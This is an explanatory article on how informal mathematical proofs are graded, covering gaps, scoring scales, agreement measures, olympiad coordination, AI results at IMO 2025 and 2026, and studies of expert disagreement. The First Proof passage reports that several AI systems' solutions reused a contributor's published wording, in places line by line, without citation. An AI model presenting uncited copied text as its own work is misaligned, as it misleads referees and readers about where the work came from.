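# Grading informal mathematical proofs without formal verification

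## What a grader of an informal proof decides

A mathematical proof establishes a statement by deriving it from axioms and earlier results. Mathematicians write nearly all their proofs for other mathematicians in ordinary language mixed with symbols, and such a text is called an informal proof. A grader judges whether the argument works. The grader may be a competition marker, a journal referee or, increasingly, a large language model, which is a program that produces text and can both write and assess proofs. Developers also train models on graders' verdicts, so a grader's mistakes can affect the proofs that later models write.

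A formal proof, by the definition David Hilbert gave about a century ago, is a sequence of formal statements in which each is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones, A and "A implies B" (Nesterov, 2026, *Can AI truly prove anything?*). A computer can check such a sequence line by line. Lean, the proof-checking language and program mathematicians use most, does this for a richer language. Nesterov knows of no mathematician who ever submitted an article written strictly in Hilbert's system, and length is one obvious reason. DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, compare an informal proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture with its Lean version. The informal proof has about 13,000 words and seventeen labelled theorems, lemmas and similar statements, while the Lean version has at least 910 declarations, the units of code that play the same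 role as those statements.

Much of the difference between a formal and an informal proof is material that the informal proof leaves to the reader. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) gives the example of a + √b = 2 + √22, from which a human reader concludes at once that a = 2 and b = 22. This is correct for whole numbers a and b, but the formal version needs a proof by contradiction that would distract readers in the middle of a longer argument. If a were not 2, rearranging and squaring the equation would give √22 as a fraction, which is impossible because √22 is irrational.

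A gap is a step that the written argument does not justify. Hamami's *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference* takes up the philosopher Don Fallis's classification of gaps, which have different causes. In an "enthymematic" gap, the author has the full argument in mind and omits what readers can easily reconstruct, so that the new ideas stand out. In an "inferential" gap, the argument in the author's mind is itself not a proof. An "untraversed" gap is a step that the author never checked. All three may appear on paper as "it follows that". A grader can try to tell them apart by filling in the step. The method in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) is to expand each step in finer detail along the author's own line of reasoning and suspect a gap wherever the expansion fails. The suspicion may be unfair, since the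 grader may know less than the intended reader.

### Slips, repairable gaps and fatal errors

A slip is a local mistake, such as a wrong index, that can be fixed without changing anything else. A repairable gap is a missing justification that a competent reader could add. A fatal error leaves the proof invalid unless someone does substantial new work.

The order in which errors appear in a proof is a poor guide to how serious they are. For *AdvancedMathBench*, a benchmark of undergraduate and doctoral-exam mathematics, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts annotate 888 proofs written by models. The experts had to read each proof to the end, because models often make minor slips before the mistake that invalidates the proof. A grader who stops at the first error may reject a sound proof over its notation, or record a trivial fault and miss the serious one.

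The boundary between repairable and fatal errors is less clear. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems unpublished research problems and asked specialists to referee the solutions. When in doubt, referees were to call for minor revisions if a mathematician who knew the area could be trusted to make the fix without further review, and major revisions otherwise.

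The philosopher D'Alessandro uses a different standard in *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, calling any error fatal if it makes the argument incorrect as stated, even where the fix is trivial. Whether experts could repair the argument without significant new mathematics is a separate question. A proof that is wrong as written can therefore still deserve credit for the theorem. One of D'Alessandro's cases is Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes. Perelman's papers contained incorrect statements and incomplete arguments. Several groups of mathematicians worked through them, found that Perelman's own methods were enough to correct them, and gave Perelman the credit. Under the First Proof rule, the same papers might well have been sent back for major revisions.

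All of this concerns validity, meaning whether the argument establishes the statement. Clarity, novelty and attribution are separate qualities, though a grader must be able to follow an argument to call it valid. Abouzaid and colleagues asked referees to comment on all of these qualities and to give correctness the greatest weight. They were to rate a comprehensible and correct solution no lower than "minor revisions", however bad its exposition or citations. One problem tested this rule. Three of the four AI systems solved it by adapting the contributor's own published proof of a related theorem, and several solutions reused that paper's wording, in places line by line, without citing it. The organisers remark that a human author would have been accused of plagiarism.

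### One proof under two hypotheses

Suppose that continuous functions f₁, f₂, f₃, … on an interval converge to a function f. The convergence is *pointwise* if at each point x the values fₙ(x) eventually come and stay within any given tolerance of f(x), where "eventually" may mean a different index at each point. It is *uniform* if, for each tolerance, one index serves every point at once. A standard theorem states that a uniform limit of continuous functions is continuous. A student hands in this proof:

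> Fix x and ε > 0. Choose N so that |f_N(x) − f(x)| < ε/3. As f_N is continuous, there is a δ > 0 such that |f_N(y) − f_N(x)| < ε/3 whenever |y − x| < δ. For every such y,
>
> |f(y) − f(x)| ≤ |f(y) − f_N(y)| + |f_N(y) − f_N(x)| + |f_N(x) − f(x)| < ε.
>
> Hence f is continuous at x.

The proof doesn't justify its bound on |f(y) − f_N(y)|. The student chose N for the point x and then used it at y, where the proof hasn't shown that f_N is close to f. Under uniform convergence, the student can fix this in one clause by choosing N so that |f_N(z) − f(z)| < ε/3 for *every* point z. The rest of the proof needs no changes, so this is a repairable gap.

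If "uniform" is replaced by "pointwise" in the theorem and the proof is left unchanged, the theorem is false. Let fₙ(x) = xⁿ on the interval from 0 to 1. The limit f is 0 everywhere except at x = 1, where it is 1, so f is not continuous. To see where the proof fails, take x = 1 and ε = 0.3, so that each term must be below 0.1, and choose N = 10. At y = 0.99, f₁₀(y) is about 0.904, which is within 0.1 of f₁₀(1) = 1. But f(y) = 0, so the term |f₁₀(y) − f(y)| is also about 0.904, which is too large. Raising N to 230 brings 0.99^N below 0.1, but f₂₃₀ is so steep near 1 that y = 0.99 is no longer within the permitted δ. The same problem occurs at every N, and no repair exists because the theorem is false.

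Good mathematicians have had trouble with the difference between pointwise and uniform convergence. According to *A two-track tour of Cauchy's Cours* (2021), Augustin-Louis Cauchy's sum theorem of 1821 seems to a modern reader to assume only pointwise convergence. Niels Henrik Abel pointed out exceptions in 1826, and in 1853 Cauchy published a modified statement, which many scholars read as adding the condition of uniform convergence.

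If the hypothesis is uniform convergence, a generous grader would reason that the student had the right condition, used the standard three-term argument, and left out a clause that any analyst supplies without thinking. A strict grader would answer that the whole content of the theorem is the difference between an N that works for x and an N that works for all points, so the student has omitted the one thing the exercise tests. The strict view seems better in an examination, but it would be pedantic in a research paper that uses the fact in passing. If the hypothesis is pointwise convergence, both graders must call the proof invalid and can differ only over partial credit.

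### The scales in use

The simplest scale has two values, valid and invalid. Competition markers usually award 0 to 7 points, following a scheme written for each problem. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) uses that scale and includes a scheme that awards 1, 2, 2 and 2 points for four steps, deducts a point for minor gaps, and caps the total at 5 if a key lemma is flawed. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses three values to train a model: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for fatal errors or critical gaps. The First Proof referees gave verdicts like a journal's: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions, or reject.

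Applied to the student's text, the scales might give these marks:

| Scale | Uniform, generous | Uniform, strict | Pointwise, generous | Pointwise, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid or invalid | valid | invalid | invalid | invalid |
| 0 to 7 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 0, 0.5 or 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Editorial verdict | minor revisions | minor revisions | reject | reject |

The marks are illustrative, but the editorial row follows from the First Proof rule, because both strict and generous graders would trust a mathematician to insert the missing clause unsupervised. On the other scales, graders must agree on how much the omission matters before they can agree on a mark.

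Partial credit lets failed proofs raise a model's average score. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had experts score university-level proofs from 0 to 1, with 0.9 as the pass mark. Many model proofs scored about 0.75. They were well constructed and plausible but had a few fatal gaps, such as confusing uniform with pointwise convergence. A scale can also penalize confident errors. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that First Proof's third batch, in October 2026, allowed negative scores for incorrect solutions, while a blank page or an acknowledged partial result scored zero on correctness.

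### Measuring a grader

To measure a grader, researchers compare its verdicts with those of experts on the same proofs. Suppose that experts judge ten proofs and find six valid and four invalid. The grader accepts five of the six valid proofs and one of the four invalid ones. Then:

- True positive rate = valid proofs accepted ÷ all valid proofs = 5/6 ≈ 0.83.
- True negative rate = invalid proofs rejected ÷ all invalid proofs = 3/4 = 0.75.
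- Leniency rate = invalid proofs accepted ÷ all invalid proofs = 1 − true negative rate = 1/4 = 0.25.

The true positive and true negative rates mean little alone, since a grader that accepts every proof has a perfect true positive rate. In the tests by Kong and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of invalid ones. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting accepted 78.9% of valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of invalid ones. The chance that an accepted proof is valid also depends on what share of the submitted proofs are valid. If only 20 in 100 are valid, as might happen with attempts at a hard problem, a grader with Claude's rates accepts about 19 valid and 50 invalid proofs, so 28% of the proofs it accepts are valid. With GPT-5.5's rates, 42% of accepted proofs are valid.

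Cohen's kappa measures how far two graders agree beyond what chance would produce. If A is the share of proofs on which they agree and C the share expected if their verdicts were unrelated, then

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C).

In the example, the grader and the experts agree on eight of the ten proofs, so A = 0.8. Each side accepts six, so C = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and κ = 0.28/0.48 ≈ 0.58. A grader that accepted all ten would agree with the experts on six, so A and C would both be 0.6 and κ would be zero.

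For numerical scores the usual measures are mean absolute error and correlation. With grader scores gᵢ and expert scores eᵢ on n proofs, whose averages are ḡ and ē,

mean absolute error = (1/n) Σ |gᵢ − eᵢ|,

correlation r = Σ (gᵢ − ḡ)(eᵢ − ē) / √( Σ (gᵢ − ḡ)² × Σ (eᵢ − ē)² ).

Suppose experts score three proofs 0, 3 and 6. A grader that scores them 1, 4 and 7 has a mean absolute error of (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1 and a correlation of exactly 1, because adding a constant to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. Another grader scores them 0, 3 and 3. Its mean absolute error is also 1, but its correlation is 9/√(6 × 18) ≈ 0.87, because it gives the best proof and the middling one the same score. Someone choosing the best of several proofs would prefer the first grader, even though it scores every proof one point too high.

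Errors reported on different scales can be compared only after converting them to the same scale. Ma and colleagues report a mean absolute error of 0.926 for their best grader on a scale of 0 to 7, which is about 0.13 on a scale of 0 to 1. Gonzalez and colleagues also report 0.13 for GPT-5.2 Pro, on a scale of 0 to 1. The two graders were tested on different proofs, so we can't conclude from this that they are equally good.

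### Why a correct answer is not enough

Many mathematics tests for models avoid grading by having a program compare the final answer with the known one. But many problems have no final answer to compare. The first problem of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which Ma and colleagues quote, asks for a proof that certain digits all exceed a given bound once a number is large enough, so the solver knows the conclusion from the start. Their other example, from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, asks for all pairs of positive integers with a certain property. The only such pair is (1, 1), which anyone might guess after trying a few small numbers. The hard part is proving that no other pair works.

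Models often reach correct answers through invalid reasoning. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) examined solutions step by step and found that logical gaps were the most common fault, with an average failure rate of 85.0% across models, followed by generalising from toy cases at 59.7%. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) found proof by example and trial and error more often in solutions that included a final answer. Both papers tested models from early 2025, and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that the gap between correct answers and correct reasoning shrinks for the best and largest models. A correct answer from these models is therefore a better indicator of a valid proof on average, but a grader can't use it to tell which of two solutions with the same answer contains an error. Shao and colleagues observe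 that models trained on answers still frequently write invalid proofs.

Knowing that a theorem is true is not enough to grade a proof of it either. DeDeo and Duede give a flawed proof of Euclid's theorem that there is no largest prime. Assume that N is the largest prime, multiply all the numbers up to N, and add one to get M. No number from 2 to N divides M, "therefore M is prime", and M is larger than N, which is a contradiction. Lean can check a proof of the theorem, but a formal proof by another route does not show that this one is valid. DeDeo and Duede call the inference to "M is prime" incorrect, and in general it is, since for N = 5, M is 121, which is 11 × 11. A generous grader could reply that the proof has assumed no prime exceeds N. Under that assumption, a composite M would have a prime factor no larger than N, and no such factor divides M. Adding one clause to say this would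 fix the step. Two careful graders could disagree about whether the author had that clause in mind, even though the proof is only six sentences long.

### Between exact checking and contested judgement

Hamami tries three ways of defining a gap by reference to formal proof, and none gives a grader a workable substitute for judgement. If a step is valid only when someone has formally derived it, then almost every published proof is full of gaps. If it is enough that a formal derivation exists, then "by the axioms, the prime number theorem holds" is a complete proof. Requiring the derivation to be *routine* sounds right, but nobody has made precise what counts as routine, and formalising a proof almost never is in practice. What counts as a gap also changes over time. Readers of Euclid long accepted steps read off from a diagram that mathematicians now count as gaps.

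Proof grading therefore lacks the certainty of an exact checker, but it still differs from marking an essay, where two good judges may disagree indefinitely without either being wrong. Someone who accepts the pointwise version of the student's proof is mistaken, as the functions xⁿ show. However, a counterexample or a missing clause settles the question only once somebody finds it. Greiffenhagen, whose study of journal refereeing draws on 95 interviews with mathematics editors, concludes that checking whether an argument is a proof is surprisingly difficult, and that mathematicians know the published literature contains many mistakes.

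## How mathematical olympiads mark proofs

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students from more than 100 countries. Contestants sit two papers of three problems each, with four and a half hours per paper, and each problem is worth up to 7 points. Markers have a few days to settle disputes, such as whether a proof should lose points for a missing clause. To limit disagreement, the organisers decide before anyone has seen a script how many points the likely partial results and errors will gain or lose. They also have two sides mark every script separately and then agree on a score.

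### One script, from marking scheme to final mark

In the fifth problem of IMO 2024, a snail called Turbo has to cross a grid of 2024 rows and 2023 columns from top to bottom. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no two monsters share a column. When Turbo meets a monster, it returns to the top row and tries again, remembering what it has found. Contestants had to find the smallest number of attempts within which Turbo can be sure of crossing.

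The answer is three. Two attempts can fail, because Turbo may meet a monster in the first cell it enters in the second row and, on the next attempt, in the first cell it enters in the third row. With three attempts, Turbo can use the first to walk along the second row until it finds the monster. If that monster is not at either end of the row, Turbo can try to pass it on the left and, if that fails, on the right. One of the two must work, since the third row has only one monster. Turbo then steps into the cell below the known monster and walks straight down, since that column can't contain another monster.

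If the monster is at an end of the row, say the left, Turbo can pass it on only one side, so it needs a different strategy. On the second attempt, Turbo goes down the grid in a staircase, alternating right and down. If it meets another monster, then on the third attempt Turbo enters that row just to the left of the monster, walks left to the first column, and goes down safely, because the only monster in the first column is above it.

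A contestant might prove that two attempts are not enough, solve the first case completely, and write that the second case is similar. Markers need to know how many points this earns. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, a chief coordinator directs the drafting of a marking scheme for each problem. The Jury, made up of the countries' team leaders and a chair, approves the schemes before the contest. The official markers are the coordinators, whom the host country brings in from around the world.

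Evan Chen, who writes online as vEnhance, was one of the coordinators for the snail problem. He explains in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025) that coordinators begin by trying to solve the problem themselves. The first draft of this scheme then took them most of a day. Writing a scheme is usually difficult because the coordinators have not seen any students' work. For this problem they had less to guess, because they had classified every strategy that achieves the minimum and so knew what any correct solution had to contain. They gave one point for the main idea of the easier case and one for the main idea of the harder case, and almost no other item in the scheme affected the marks. The imaginary contestant would therefore probably get 1 out of 7. Saying that the second case is similar earns nothing, because the contestant has not found the idea that this case needs.

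After the exam, the contestant's team leader and deputy mark the script, and the coordinators mark it independently using the same approved scheme. Students write in their own languages, so the leader translates where necessary, although vEnhance could often follow a solution to the snail problem from its pictures alone. The scripts arrived in the afternoon, vEnhance read them from about three o'clock until one in the morning, and the meetings began the next day.

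Two coordinators then meet representatives of the country, normally the leader and deputy. The leader tries to make the best honest case for the student, while the coordinators try to treat all countries alike. According to vEnhance, the meetings are friendlier than the IMO joke that leaders are defence lawyers and coordinators are prosecutors. Several of vEnhance's meetings on the snail problem were spent mostly on explaining, with diagrams, exactly what earned each of the two points.

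If the leader and the coordinators agree, they sign a form with the score. If they can't agree, they take the dispute to the problem captain, who leads the coordinators for that problem, and then to the chief coordinator. If the leader and the chief coordinator still disagree, the Jury decides by a simple majority after hearing the chief coordinator's recommendation. Because the host country supplies the coordinators, the leader and deputy of the country that proposed the problem coordinate the host students' scripts. The European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO) has a separate committee for disputes between leaders and its chief coordinator. EGMO's *appeal committee* document requires the committee to follow the approved marking scheme, which it may change only in special situations and with the consent of the chair of the Jury and the chief coordinator. An appeal can correct how someone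 applied the scheme, but it can't normally change how many points the scheme deducts for an omission.

### Why few scripts get middling marks

Most scripts on the snail problem scored 0, 1 or 7. At IMO 2026, 31 of the 36 marks for the United States, a strong team, were also 0, 1 or 7, according to the IMO's *Team Score Distribution*. A strong team gets more sevens than most, so these figures don't describe the contest as a whole, but they show that even good students seldom end up with a partly complete solution.

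Olympiad scores tend to fall near 0 or 7, partly because many problems depend on one or two ideas. A student who finds them can usually complete the proof, but one who doesn't may have only examples and easy observations after several hours' work. The marking method also contributes. Markers commonly decide first whether a script is essentially a solution. If it is, they start from 7 and take points off for gaps. If it isn't, they start from 0 and add points for real progress, so a long script without the main idea scores low, however much of it is correct.

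Contestants get middling marks when a problem has a substantial result on the way to the solution. Three of the six Americans scored 4 on the third problem in 2026, which suggests that the marking scheme awarded 4 points for reaching a common stopping point.

The third problem of IMO 2025, which vEnhance also coordinated, had several such stages. It concerns functions f from the positive integers to the positive integers for which f(a) always divides

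b^a − f(b)^f(a),

and it asks for the smallest constant c such that f(n) ≤ cn for every such function. The answer is 4. A full solution has to prove that f(n) never exceeds 4n and also give a function which shows that no smaller constant will do. Nearly all correct solutions passed through the same intermediate results, so the coordinators could attach points to those.

Students still made mistakes that the scheme had not covered well. Some gave a function that worked except that it had f(2) = 8. This fails at a = b = 2, because 8 would have to divide 2² − 8⁸, and it divides 8⁸ but not 2². Changing f(2) to 4 fixes the function, so a generous marker could treat the mistake as a slip, but a strict one could object that the student was asked for an example and didn't give a valid one. Other students made a small, fixable mistake in counting factors of 2 and got too low a value of c. A program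 that compared only final answers would give them no marks, even if the rest of their argument was sound.

Coordinators also had to decide how much credit to give arguments that relied on unproved claims. Some students correctly deduced that f(p) = 1 for large primes p, but only by assuming, without proving it, that f takes the value 1 at some number greater than 1. Small differences in wording mattered too. A student might claim a result for some prime, for all sufficiently large primes or for all odd primes, and these are different achievements. The marker might have to tell them apart in Persian or Mongolian, although vEnhance found bad handwriting a bigger obstacle than foreign languages.

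When a student uses an unexpected method, a complete proof is easier to score than an incomplete one, at least in principle. The IMO says that full marks require a complete and correct argument, so a valid proof can earn 7 even if it looks nothing like the official solution. For an incomplete proof, the marking scheme awards points for stages that the student's method may not include. The coordinators then have to judge how far along the student is and compare the script with others on the same problem.

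The 2025 team also spent a lot of time arguing about a deduction for an error that, as far as vEnhance recalls, no student made. Its scheme was harsh, and vEnhance several times had to call over the problem captain to assure a leader that it was that strict. A different committee could reasonably have chosen a milder scheme, so agreement on marks at the IMO depends partly on agreeing to apply one set of choices to everybody.

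### The Putnam and the USA olympiad

The USA Mathematical Olympiad follows the IMO's format closely, with six problems over two days, each worth 7 points. The William Lowell Putnam Competition, for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, has twelve problems, each marked from 0 to 10. Putnam markers give partial credit only for substantial progress and rarely use the scores from 3 to 7, so the longer scale doesn't produce finer marking. Scripts that don't solve the problem mostly get 0, 1 or 2, and those that do mostly get 8, 9 or 10.

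Neither contest has anyone like the IMO's team leader, who reads the student's script in advance and argues for it in person. The markers can compare scripts and consult each other, but if they overlook an unusual argument, nobody present is responsible for pointing it out.

### How often markers disagree

There is little public evidence on how closely olympiad markers agree. The IMO publishes every contestant's final mark on every problem (3,996 marks for the 666 contestants of 2026), but these are the marks that leaders and coordinators settled on together. Calculating a kappa or a mean absolute error would require the marks each side had in mind before they met.

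According to vEnhance, the chief coordinator in 2024 reported that the team never had to consider taking a dispute to the final Jury meeting. In 2025 the third problem went smoothly, while most of the others "had a really rough time", though vEnhance does not say how many marks were disputed or changed. A lack of appeals to the Jury is weak evidence that the markers agreed at the start. A leader may accept a mark because the scheme is clear, because the coordinators have seen a hundred other scripts, or because one point won't change the colour of a medal. Experiments in which mathematicians judge the same proof independently are a better guide to how far their judgements differ.

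### Who marked the AI scripts of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a score of 35 out of 42 at IMO 2025 for solving the first five of the six problems. They used different markers, and OpenAI arranged its own. In an announcement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei wrote that three former IMO medallists graded each proof. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* calls the exercise an internal test and says the three worked independently.

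Official IMO coordinators marked Google DeepMind's solutions by the same criteria as students' solutions, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score of 35 points.

Official coordinators may not have followed the official procedure, however. An unnamed coordinator complained, in *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator*, that representatives of AI companies had walked around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to assess scripts on the spot. The coordinator does not name the companies, so the complaint may not apply to Google DeepMind's certified score. The coordinator objected that such assessments are made without the confidential marking scheme, the leaders' arguments, or the discussion with other coordinators that keeps marks consistent,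 and that no formal agreement governed how AI systems took part. A company could keep a poor result quiet, whereas students' marks are made public even when they are zero.

The choice of markers matters little for a complete and clearly written proof, since any competent marker should give it 7. Both companies also published their proofs, so others could check them. One reader who commented on the coordinator's complaint went through both companies' solutions to problems 1, 4 and 5 and expected all of them to get full marks, though OpenAI's solution to problem 4 went on for a long time without making progress.

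The choice matters more when a proof has a small gap. The minimum score for a gold medal in 2025 was 35, so losing a single point on any of the five solutions would have reduced either result to a silver. Former medallists can judge whether a proof works, but without the confidential scheme they can't know which omissions lost students a point that year, and the scheme for the third problem was severe. OpenAI's 35 is therefore good evidence that its five proofs were correct, and slightly weaker evidence of the score the coordinators would have given.

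In 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu both announced perfect scores of 42. The available accounts, which come largely from the companies, indicate that the IMO had both sets of scripts marked. GMA's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports that Xiaohongshu said it had submitted its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading and described its result as a perfect score under the official judging process. 中华网's *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026), a promotional item on a Chinese news portal, reports that Huawei took part at the IMO's invitation and quotes Dolinar congratulating it on 42 points. Neither account names the markers or mentions coordinators. Official coordinators probably did the work, but this is less certain than for Google DeepMind in 2025, and it is unclear how closely the marking resembled the coordination of a student's script.

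Other claims about the 2026 problems had even less support. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and announced that each had scored 42 out of 42. GMA's report of this does not say who marked the solutions, so the scores are weak evidence, though the models may well have solved every problem.

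Even official marking covers only the written proof. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* quotes Dolinar as saying in 2025 that the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they used, whether people had helped, and whether the results could be reproduced. Invigilators watch the students work, but there was only the companies' word that the AI systems had kept to the time limits and received no human help.

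## How far expert mathematicians agree on whether a proof is valid

Education researchers have studied how far mathematicians agree by giving several of them the same short proofs and asking each one to judge alone whether they are valid. Selden and Selden wrote in 2003 that mathematicians show "remarkably uniform agreement" about validity, but they had tested only students, as Inglis and Alcock point out in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012).

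### Verdicts on short proofs

In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) interviewed eight research-active mathematicians at a regional university in the southern United States, who thought aloud as they read up to eight arguments. Weber presented the first four as students' attempts to prove that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n. The others were longer, and Weber presented them as coming from submissions to an expository journal. Only two participants had time for all eight.

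Inglis and Alcock gave the same four short arguments to 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates at Loughborough University in Britain. They added one of Weber's longer arguments, about primes, and a new one about the integral of 1/x. The participants read each argument on a screen that tracked their eye movements, took as long as they liked, and chose "valid" or "invalid". The table shows how many chose each answer.

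| Argument | Weakness | Weber, mathematicians | Inglis and Alcock, mathematicians | Inglis and Alcock, undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd and even cases | Says that one more than a multiple of 3 is divisible by 3 | 0 valid, 8 invalid | 0 valid, 12 invalid | 9 valid, 9 invalid |
| Contradiction, with cases 3k + 1 and 3k + 2 | Awkward order | 7 valid, 1 invalid | 7 valid, 5 invalid | 11 valid, 7 invalid |
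| "n·n = 3x, thus 3 divides n" | Omits a fact about primes | 2 valid, 5 invalid, 1 undecided | 5 valid, 7 invalid | 4 valid, 14 invalid |
| Starts from n = 3m | Assumes the conclusion | 0 valid, 8 invalid | 0 valid, 12 invalid | 11 valid, 7 invalid |
| Integral of 1/x as a limit | Leaves definitions and a limit step unstated | not used | 6 valid, 6 invalid | 11 valid, 7 invalid |
| Infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 1 | Uses a false claim | 0 valid, 8 invalid | 0 valid, 12 invalid | 8 valid, 10 invalid |

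Three of the arguments contain a plain error, and the mathematicians in the two studies rejected them in all 60 of their verdicts. The undergraduates accepted the same three arguments in 28 of 54 verdicts. The error is least obvious in the argument about primes, because the theorem is true. The argument relies on the claim that every number leaving remainder 1 on division by 4 has a prime factor that does the same. This is false for 21, which leaves remainder 1 although its prime factors, 3 and 7, both leave remainder 3.

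On the other three arguments, two mathematicians picked at random from the twelve at Loughborough would agree less than half the time. Across all six, they would agree 73% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.29. These figures don't estimate how often mathematicians disagree about proofs in general, because the researchers chose the arguments and half of them were contestable.

### Missed errors and different standards

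Inglis and Alcock offer two explanations for the disagreements, apart from complaints about style. Some mathematicians may have noticed problems that others missed, in which case a short conversation should lead them to agree. Or they may hold different standards of validity, in which case a conversation might not change anyone's judgment.

Weber's interviews support the second explanation for the five-line argument that ends "thus 3 divides n". All eight participants saw the gap and knew the fact that fills it: if a prime divides a product, it divides one of the factors. The omission matters because the same five lines with 4 in place of 3 would prove something false, since 4 divides 2² but not 2. The participants couldn't settle whether the student was entitled to use the fact without stating it. One called the proof invalid, reasoning that the exercise would be "silly" if the class already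 knew the fact. Another declined to decide without knowing what the course had covered.

The argument about 1/x raises a similar problem. It starts with the usual formula for the integral of x^k, which fails at k = −1, rewrites it as (x^(k+1) − 1)/(k + 1) plus a constant, and lets k approach −1. The limit is ln x. One mathematician objected that the proof leaves out its definitions of the exponential and the logarithm, but added "I bet it works". Another thought it was probably valid but had many assumptions "hidden under the hood". The argument also assumes that the limit of the integrals is the integral of the limit. This holds because x^k converges uniformly to 1/x on any closed interval of positive numbers, but a strict grader could ask for that justification, as with the student's proof about continuous functions.

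Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research-active mathematicians to judge one purported proof in undergraduate calculus, and the group disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians did, and those who rejected it were more confident. Most of those who had accepted the proof kept their verdict after seeing an objection that other mathematicians had raised. Inglis and colleagues conclude that contemporary mathematicians have no single standard of validity. People do defend a verdict once they have given it, so the result probably overstates the difference in standards somewhat, but that would not explain why applied and pure mathematicians differed.

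A later study narrows that conclusion. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians whether five arguments qualified as proofs. A computer-assisted proof was accepted by 62% and a visual one by 39%, while over 98% agreed on each of the other three (figures from Davies, Alcock and Jones, 2021). Participants considered the two disputed proofs atypical and knew that colleagues might judge them differently. Mathematicians therefore seem to agree very well on an ordinary proof written at the expected level of detail. They disagree when the type of argument is unusual, or when they don't know what its author may assume.

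Experts also judge a proof differently depending on who they think wrote it. Six of Weber's eight participants said that they would check a student's proof differently from a mathematician's, and most of the differences were to the student's disadvantage. One explained that a colleague's odd step gets a second look, but a student's is usually "nonsense", and grading would never end if those steps got a second look too. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians evaluations of proof* (2021) reports the same tendency in practice. Its nine mathematicians judged identical arguments more critically when they believed a student had written them. A language model is neither a student nor a colleague, so anyone who collects expert verdicts on its proofs has to tell the experts which standard to apply.

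Mathematicians can still miss errors, because they rarely derive each step. Weber counted 225 occasions when a participant read an assertion that needed checking. In 122 cases, the participant accepted it at once, without comment. In another 77, the participant hesitated and then found a reason to accept it, but only 15 of those reasons amounted to a proof, and 19 came from trying examples. After checking only a = 2, one mathematician accepted that 3^a + 1 leaves remainder 2 on division by 8 for every even a. The claim is true, but checking a single example would also lead a reader to accept some false claims.

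In the eye-tracking data, the mathematicians spent 45% of their reading time on formulas, compared with 55% for the undergraduates, and looked back and forth between neighbouring lines more often. Inglis and Alcock infer that the mathematicians were working out the unstated reasons that connect one line to the next. A reader who does this can supply a reason that the proof's author never had.

### Different weight for the same error

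Graders who agree that a proof contains an error may still disagree about how many points to deduct. *How mathematicians assign points to student proofs* (Miller, Engelke Infante and Weber, 2018) examines scoring as a separate question from validity. In *Mathematics Professors’ Evaluation of Students’ Proofs*, four professors scored undergraduates' proofs of elementary theorems out of 10, and their scores differed by at least 3 points on several proofs.

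Graders can disagree about how much a flaw matters even when neither has missed an error. In *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), a graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate teaching assistant and a language model each used the same criteria to grade 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question from a computer science course. When the two assistants disagreed, it was often because one had missed an error. When the model disagreed with an assistant, it had often judged the same mistake more severely or marked a student down for skipping steps that the course allowed students to skip.

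### Agreement in recent grading projects

The teaching assistants chose the same grade for the quality of the solution in 86.67% of cases, and for the quality of the writing in 95.33%. Projects that collect expert verdicts on proofs by language models report similar figures:

| Project | Human graders | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Open Proof Corpus | 13 former olympiad contestants or finalists in national selection | 90.4% on correct or incorrect |
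| ProofBench | 5 experts with olympiad or Putnam-level experience | 87.5% within one point out of 7 |
| GTBench | 3 experienced graders of graduate mathematics | kappa of 0.48 to 0.83 between pairs |

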